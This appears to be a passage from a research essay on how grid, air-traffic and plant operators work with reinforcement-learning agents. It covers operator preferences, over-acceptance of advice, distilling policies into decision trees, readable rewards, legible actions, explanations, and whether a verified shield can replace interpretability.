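Operators' preferences may be stable and still be poor. The clearest comparison of operators' knowledge with computation comes from PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States and publishes a list of 109 switching solutions that draw on operators' knowledge and offline studies. In *Towards Smart Corrective Switching*, Balasubramanian, Sahraei-Ardakani and colleagues (2016) compared this list with a program, using 167 hourly snapshots of the real grid from July 2013.

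For each failure that would break a line or voltage limit, the program simulated switching off each of the 100 nearest lines and looked for the greatest improvement. It found a solution for almost all of these failures, while PJM's list had one for only 3%. When the list did have one, the program's best solution was almost always at least as good. Han and colleagues cite the study as showing that computed switching is superior.

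That judgement is fair of the list but less fair of the operators. In most cases the program also identified PJM's solution as beneficial, so what the operators knew was largely right, but they had written down too little of it. The study also did not test operators at their desks, where they can change generator output or work out a remedy that isn't on the list.

Operators have other reasons to be wary of switching. *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy. Part II* (2018) lists a reduced security margin, possible instability and wear on circuit breakers. The concern about wear is easy to check. Han and colleagues report that breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. A breaker that lasts for 20,000 operations would survive about 27 years of switching twice a day, but only about 69 days of switching every five minutes. Wear is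 therefore a good reason to refuse an agent that switches constantly, but not a strong objection to occasional corrective switching.

### Adopting a new strategy, and refusing one

Operators sometimes adopt an agent's unfamiliar strategy. Google's data-centre operators first used an AI system that only made recommendations. According to the trade publication CFOtech, they praised it for revealing new practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment instead of less. They complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Google then let a new version act directly, but within safety constraints that, according to DeepMind (2018), the operators had defined.

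This is the companies' own account, and it doesn't show how much the new practice saved. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings may be of little use in predicting what other sites can achieve.

Cases in which an operator refused a plan and turned out to be right are harder to find, partly because nobody carries out a rejected plan. The closest evidence comes from later checks. For example, most of Westerbeck and colleagues' candidate plans for one test grid failed a full power-flow calculation. An operator who distrusted the unchecked plans would usually have been right, although the calculation exposed the problems without an operator's help.

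Experience also teaches people where their tools fail. Air traffic controllers learn from their own work and from colleagues to recognise unusual cases in which they should check a tool's output, according to *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026). *Trustworthy AI* (2025) adds that they learn when it may be necessary to ignore a warning. If a log recorded only that a controller ignored a warning, an informed decision would look like carelessness.

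### Accepting too much

Good advice can help operators. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 people deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI adviser and some without. The adviser combined reinforcement learning with a model built from expert knowledge. They report that it supported decision-making, reduced perceived workload and improved people's awareness of the situation.

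The reward for the adviser's learning component penalised only the distance between the plant's measurements and their targets, so operators would have to notice for themselves if its advice left them no way to recover. Operators got better results with a good adviser, but that does not show they would notice such advice.

Other experiments give reason for doubt. In the 2015 study, the five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, and some participants said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. One wrote that they "had no reason to distrust" them. The researchers had told participants the suggestions would always solve the conflict, so accepting them was not reckless. But an agent that counted each acceptance as approval would have learned very little about what these controllers preferred.

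Pressure seems to make the problem worse. At Shannon, controllers accepted 57% of advice in light traffic and 75% in heavy traffic. Westin suggests that they may not have fully evaluated the advice when time was short. If so, operators' choices are least informative in the busy periods when an agent most needs guidance.

Over-acceptance can also distort later training. If operators accept 95% of an agent's plans and designers train its successor on the control-room logs, the successor will mostly learn the first agent's habits, which the operators appear to have endorsed. Designers can reduce this problem by recording what operators would do, in at least a sample of cases, before showing them any advice.

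Doing so would also give operators practice. People who stop solving problems by hand may lose the skill that made their judgement valuable, but experiments lasting a few hours can't measure this. Air traffic controllers have some protection because they are trained never to rely solely on a tool, and they compare one tool with another. Grid operators could adopt the same rule, as long as their second tool doesn't use the same model as the first.

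### Norms for the role

If preferences vary with the person, the question and the workload, perhaps an agent should not aim to satisfy them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another.

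Control rooms already rely partly on standards that do not depend on who is on shift, such as the N-1 rule and the minimum distance between aircraft. An agent that followed such standards would behave the same for the day team and the night team, which matters because each must understand what the other has left running. Personalised advice could make this harder, a drawback that Westin and colleagues raise. Regulators could also test an agent as they test people. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a regulated assessment framework to AI agents.

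Written procedures are incomplete. New England's grid operator allows corrective switching only in well-documented situations, and PJM's much longer list of remedies covered 3% of the problem failures. An agent limited to listed remedies could rarely help by switching.

But a procedure can also govern how to act. A typical entry in PJM's list tells operators to study a switching action and then request it from the companies concerned. An agent could follow the same steps when proposing a switching action that isn't on the list. A control room could also require every plan to include a tested way to return to the reference topology, and require the agent to alert someone before entering a state the operators have never seen.

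Individual preferences would still matter within those rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value for another, and much of plant control is like that. If the standards allow an aircraft to pass either in front of another or behind it, the controller's own preference is a sensible way to decide.

### Testing whether a preference is only a habit

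Some operator preferences are based on safety knowledge that the written criteria miss, while others reflect only what the operator is used to. The two kinds can look identical in a log, and the Swedish questionnaire shows that operators' own explanations may not distinguish them either.

Researchers could test operators' judgment by asking them to choose between grid plans that score equally on TenneT's four criteria. They would show some pairs again, disguised so that operators wouldn't recognize them, and set aside inconsistent choices. They would then simulate the chosen and rejected plans under conditions the criteria don't cover, such as a wrong wind forecast, a second outage or an urgent return to the reference topology.

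If the rejected plans failed more often, the operators' preference would reflect knowledge about safety, and the designers could look for the cause and write a constraint against it. The test need not be large. If 4% of chosen plans and 12% of rejected ones failed, about 180 plans of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even if familiar and unfamiliar switching plans failed equally often, familiarity might still make the grid safer, because a person may have to take over. Researchers could test this in a training simulator by timing how long operators take to restore the grid after faults in familiar and unfamiliar switching states. If operators were slower in the unfamiliar states, it would be reasonable to avoid those states until they had practised. If practice removed the difference and operators still rejected the unfamiliar plans, their preference would probably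 be a habit, and the public would pay for it whenever the rejected plan was cheaper.

Even then, the simulator might leave out the danger the operators had in mind. The shutdown plan that lost the plasma at TCV had looked safe until a small position error occurred in the real machine. An agent should therefore depart from an apparent habit gradually, starting on quiet days and in states from which operators can easily return.

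## Can interpretability be trained for?

Operators may have to take over from an agent, which is easier if they can follow what it has been doing. Interpretability depends on the agent's policy and on the operator, so unlike a safety margin or a recovery path, it can't be calculated from just the state of the plant and a model of how the plant responds.

Interpretability is hard to put into a reward because the reward scores only states and actions. Suppose one agent follows the rule "close the coupler when every line is below 80%", and another uses a neural network with a million weights that chooses the same action in every state. Both earn the same return under any such reward, even though an operator can read the rule in seconds and can't read the network at all.

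Operators who ask for an interpretable agent may want to predict its next action, to understand why it took an action, or to inspect the whole policy for faults. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, an operator may correctly predict that an agent will charge a storage tank every evening without knowing why, and be surprised on the evening it doesn't. A reward can make an agent somewhat easier to predict, because predictability depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the observer. Inspection usually requires a different kind of policy.

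### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a line is above 90% of its limit, that lead to an action. Its questions and final actions are its nodes. Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a neural network first and then copied it into a tree, a process called distillation. Their algorithm, VIPER, works like this:

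1. Run the network and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose.
3. Draw a sample that favours the states where a mistake would cost most, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the tree, record the states it visits, label them with the network's choices and add them to the collection.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then keep the tree that does best in tests.

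Step 4 matters because the tree's mistakes take it into states that the network would never have reached. In step 3, the chance of drawing a state is proportional to

$$\ell(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s, a)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the network's expected return from state $s$ and $Q^*(s, a)$ is its expected return if it first takes action $a$. On a quiet grid, the network's own choice might be worth 100 and the worst action 99. Just before an overload, they might be worth 100 and 20. The state before the overload is then 80 times as likely to enter the sample.

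This weighting is needed because a tree can agree with the network almost everywhere and still fail. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which a policy that differs from the best policy at a single step earns no reward, while one that almost never agrees with the best policy earns nearly the maximum reward.

The weighting also made the trees much smaller. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score in the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21.

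| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes without the weighting |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The VIPER tree had to be six times as large to gain the last point of score. A person could still trace any one decision through at most 16 questions, but few would read all 769 nodes. For a simulated running robot, a tree kept 96% of the network's reward but needed 9,757 nodes, so a person could hardly inspect it.

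Small trees did help the researchers find and repair a fault. They used a program to check a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They traced this failure to a region where the tree chose a bad action, and added one node to correct it. The program then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, so copying it into a tree probably introduced the fault. Engineers who distil a policy therefore need to test the copy as a new controller.

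### Newer trees and programs

Later work has improved compact policies but has not established how well people understand them. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 small policies and wrote them out as plain step-by-step code. They used computing time to estimate how hard it would be for a person to work out one action, and file size to estimate how hard it would be to read the whole policy.

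The two measures can rank policies differently. A deep tree is quick to use because each decision follows only one branch, but it may take longer to read than a small neural network. No type of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of return and simplicity on a simulated moon lander, and a tree did in Pong. None of the compact policies solved Seaquest, a game with 180 state variables. This is discouraging for power grids, since even a 118-node test grid has more variables.

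Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) show in *ReShap* that a copy's agreement with the original network can be a misleading guide to its performance. On the moon lander, one tree chose the same action as its network in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the network's return. A copy based on logistic regression, which uses weighted sums instead of questions, agreed in only 73% of states but earned almost twice the network's return. Trees did much better in Ms. Pac-Man, where they almost exactly matched two networks. ReShap fits its copies only to states that the network visits. Kohler and colleagues found that this works worse than also using states the copy visits, as VIPER does, so adding those states might narrow the gap on the moon lander.

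Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out what a Ms. Pac-Man tree would do in four situations. The tree identified features by number instead of name, asking, for example, whether feature 13 was above 0.81. People could therefore answer correctly by following the tree as a flow chart, without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing food or fleeing a ghost. The published diagram also stops after three levels, whereas the reported scores come from the full tree.

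Other researchers write policies as short programs. According to Bastani and colleagues, such policies still performed worse than neural networks in 2018, even at balancing a pole on a cart. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) builds scheduling programs from concepts people can understand. Deeper programs can perform better but are harder to read, so the researchers limited the depth to four. *Information Templates* (2025) describes another option, a method called SYMPOL that trains the final tree directly and so avoids the loss from converting a smoother model into a tree.

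Designers can also prune a finished tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) found that removing branches did not reduce reward at first, and sometimes increased it, but removing too many made the policy worse. According to the paper, user studies are still needed to show whether smaller trees help people. *DiPRL* (2026), which trains policies as programs, also leaves tests with people to future work. Performance losses from these methods range from zero to more than half, and none of these studies tested whether a plant's operators could predict or correct the agent better.

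### Rewards that people can read

Designers can make the reward readable even if the policy isn't. This helps people understand what an agent is trying to achieve, though not necessarily what it will do next. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) tried this approach on simulated fast jets, using a method that learns from comparisons between flights.

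The method first gives each flight an overall score that fits the comparisons. A tree then sorts the moments of every flight into groups, called leaves, using questions about altitude, distance and so on. The reward for leaf $l$ is

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i / T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

where $g_i$ is the score of flight $i$, $T_i$ is its length and $n_{il}$ is the number of steps it spends in the leaf. Suppose two 20-step flights score 40 and 10, or 2 and 0.5 per step. If a leaf contains six steps from the better flight and three from the worse one, its reward is 1.5. The method adds the questions that most reduce the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, then removes those that contribute too little.

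Bewley and colleagues tested these trees against neural-network rewards on three tasks, using up to 1,000 comparisons for each. The table shows how far an agent's performance fell below that of an agent planning with the true reward, as a share of the gap between the true-reward agent and a random one.

| Task | Neural-network reward | Reward tree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Follow another jet | 0% | 12% |
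| Chase another jet | −3% | 4% |
| Approach a runway | 1.4% | 5% |

These are medians over ten repeats, and a negative figure means the agent did better than with the true reward. The trees reduced performance somewhat but had only about 20 leaves.

The best tree for the chase task had 17 leaves. It included the minimum safe altitude of 50, and the agent went below this in only eight of 500 flights. But the true reward favoured staying at a distance of 20 from the other jet, and the tree's smallest distance threshold was 43.3. An instructor who read the tree could have noticed this and asked for more comparisons of close flights.

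A program made these comparisons using a known formula, without any pilots. The method tolerated wrong answers in up to about 20% of comparisons, but real pilots may also disagree with one another or care about something that the 30 available features don't describe. The agent also chose its actions by searching through the predictions of five neural networks, so even a pilot who had memorized the reward tree might not foresee its next action.

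### Rewarding behaviour that looks simple

If the operator mainly wants predictable behaviour, the designer can reward something measurable that usually goes with it. On a grid, topological depth is one such stand-in. Another is closeness to a familiar controller, which a designer can reward by maximising

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\, E\left[\sum_t d\big(a_t, a_t^{\text{ref}}\big)\right]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the return, $a_t^{\text{ref}}$ is what the familiar controller would do and $d$ measures the difference between the two actions. At the ETA factory, such a penalty could have discouraged the agent's unfamiliar use of the storage tank. A larger $\lambda$ leaves the agent less room to improve on the old controller.

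Agents can score well on a stand-in for interpretability without becoming easier to understand. An agent that splits a different substation every hour never exceeds a depth of one, but its operators may be unable to predict which one it will split next. A penalty for switching would help, but the agent might then do nothing for most of the day and make one drastic change for reasons nobody can follow. Predictability is also weak evidence of competence. One of the Ms. Pac-Man networks in *ReShap* chose the same action at every step, so a tree with a single node copied it perfectly.

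Westin and colleagues asked air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden to rate whether they understood why the system had suggested a solution. In one Italian scenario, all the controllers saw the same optimised advice with the same explanation, but those who usually kept a distance between aircraft similar to the one in the advice rated their understanding higher. Familiar advice may be easier to understand, but people may also say they understand advice when they agree with it, so designers shouldn't train an agent on these ratings alone.

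### Actions that reveal a plan

Roboticists have developed two more precise ways to reward predictable behaviour. *Legible* actions help an observer work out the agent's goal early. If an observer sees action $a$, the probability they should assign to goal $G$ is

$$P(G \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(a \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

Suppose an agent will send one aircraft either behind another or in front of it, and the controller considers the two equally likely. If the agent starts with a 5-degree turn 40% of the time under either plan, the controller learns nothing about the plan from that turn. If it starts with a 20-degree turn 30% of the time when going behind and 3% of the time when going in front, seeing that turn raises the probability of "behind" to 91%. A designer can reward the agent for choosing actions that raise the probability an observer would assign to its true plan,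 though the larger turn may use more fuel.

*Explicable planning* instead looks for a plan close to the one the operator expects. It minimises the plan's cost plus a penalty for differing from the expected plan. For example, the lowest-cost plan might have a cost of 100 and differ in six steps, while another has a cost of 104 and differs in one. With a penalty of one point per step, the totals are 106 and 105, so the agent chooses the second plan, accepting a 4% higher cost to stay closer to what its operator expects.

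Revealing the goal and avoiding surprise can conflict, because an exaggerated turn may make the goal clear but still surprise the controller. Both also require a model of the observer. A new operator and one with 20 years' experience may expect different plans, and an agent that uses one model for both will confuse at least one of them. Researchers developed these ideas mainly for people watching robots move. Grid operators seldom watch every action and may care more about the state of the grid after a plan is carried out.

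### Explanations added afterwards

A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and add explanations of its decisions, which does not reduce performance if the agent acts on its own. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines two common kinds of explanation. A saliency map shows which inputs most influenced a decision, and reward decomposition shows how much each part of the reward contributed. Both are meant to help people understand why an agent acted as it did.

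In data from 32 controllers in the Italian and Swedish experiments, the amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded, though responses tended to be less favourable when they saw more. Westin and colleagues compared three displays. The simplest showed only the advised heading, the next added a diagram of headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the fullest also explained the solution in text.

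Westin and colleagues plausibly suggest that the fuller displays made it easier for controllers to notice when the advice aimed for a different distance than they would have chosen. If so, the explanation worked, because it is meant to help controllers make an informed decision rather than to make them agree. But controllers did not have to predict the system's next suggestion in the experiment, so the results can't establish how well they understood the system.

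*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) provides the best evidence that professionals can use explanations to diagnose an agent. Controllers thought aloud as they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, manage simulated traffic on a display that marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant. They saw that Hawk treated one aircraft catching up with another as a risk, although their speeds differed by only 12 knots, and concluded that it was too cautious. They could not have learned this as easily from Hawk's instructions alone. But the think-aloud method doesn't measure how often such diagnoses are right, or whether controllers would then predict Hawk's behavior better.

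Many other studies recruit people without professional experience. *xSRL* (2024) asked 270 students and online participants, among other things, what an agent would probably do in a risky state. *Let people fail!* (2024) had novices run a simulated nuclear plant with an agent they could ask for advice. Such studies can compare explanations cheaply, but novices have no established way of running the plant that the agent's behaviour might conflict with.

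An explanation can also be convincing but false. In *ReShap*, a language model turns a path through a tree into prose. One example says that the agent acted because a feature "exceeded its root threshold", but that threshold is a rule in the tree, not in the neural network that originally played the game. If engineers used the moon-lander tree to explain its network, the tree would give the wrong action in 22% of states. An operator who relied on it could be confidently wrong, perhaps in the rare states that matter most.

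### Is a shield enough?

Some engineers would accept an opaque policy as long as a verified shield checks its actions, because the shield's guarantee does not depend on anyone understanding the agent. Making the policy readable may also reduce its performance or introduce a new fault, as happened in the simplified Pong game. This argument is strong for a tokamak, where control is too fast for people.

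The opposing view is that an operator who may have to take over must already understand the agent. If the shield's model is wrong or a limit is missing, the operator may have to step in with several substations in unfamiliar states and only minutes to decide what to undo, which leaves little time to learn how the agent works. *Trustworthy AI* similarly argues that air traffic controllers must be able to connect an agent's behaviour to the circumstances in which they encounter it.

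People may also refuse to use a good controller because they don't understand it. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) reports that operators may switch off advanced process controllers whose actions they do not understand or trust. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) makes the same point about facility managers, who are legally responsible for safety and comfort and may have to explain failures to tenants or regulators. With a shield, managers can be more confident that an action is within limits, but they still can't explain why the building was cold.

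Not all supporters of this view want a readable policy. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) argue in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that engineers should design explanations into a system from the start, and they illustrate this with a nuclear example. Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend introducing AI tools on the grid gradually, so that operators can learn and build trust. Operators could learn a lot about an opaque agent this way, but mostly about how it behaves under ordinary conditions.

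The two sides disagree most about what an operator needs to know when taking over from the agent. The state of the grid and a safe way back may be enough, without the agent's reasons. But if the agent has split a substation to prepare for a storm, an operator who doesn't know why may close the coupler and remove the protection just before it is needed.

### An experiment to decide

Researchers could test this with professional grid operators in a training simulator. All the operators would use the same agent and shield and prepare for the same amount of time. One group would practise ordinary operation. A second would practise recovering from the states the agent tends to create, without any explanation of its actions. A third would study the agent's policy or explanations and practise predicting its actions.

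The researchers would then stop the agent without warning, sometimes after a fault the shield did not cover. They would measure how quickly each group of operators restored the grid and how many limits it broke while doing so. Before the takeovers, they would ask operators to predict the agent's actions in new situations and to find faults planted in its policy. Some explanations should be wrong, to test whether operators notice.

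They should also check whether operators trust the agent blindly. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) records people's decisions before and after they see advice, and measures how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. If operators are initially right and the agent is wrong in 40 cases, and the operators keep their answer in 30 of them, they score 75%. An explanation that lowers this score is harmful, even if operators like it.

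If the group that studied the agent recovered no better than the group that practised recovery, a shield and good recovery training would probably be enough for that grid. If those who studied the agent recovered faster and broke fewer limits, especially after faults the shield did not cover, operators would have good reason to insist on understanding the agent first.

The researchers would test whether training can make an agent more interpretable by repeating the prediction test with a second agent, trained with a penalty for complicated or unfamiliar actions. If its actions scored as simpler but operators predicted them no better, the penalty would have reduced the agent's return without making it more predictable.
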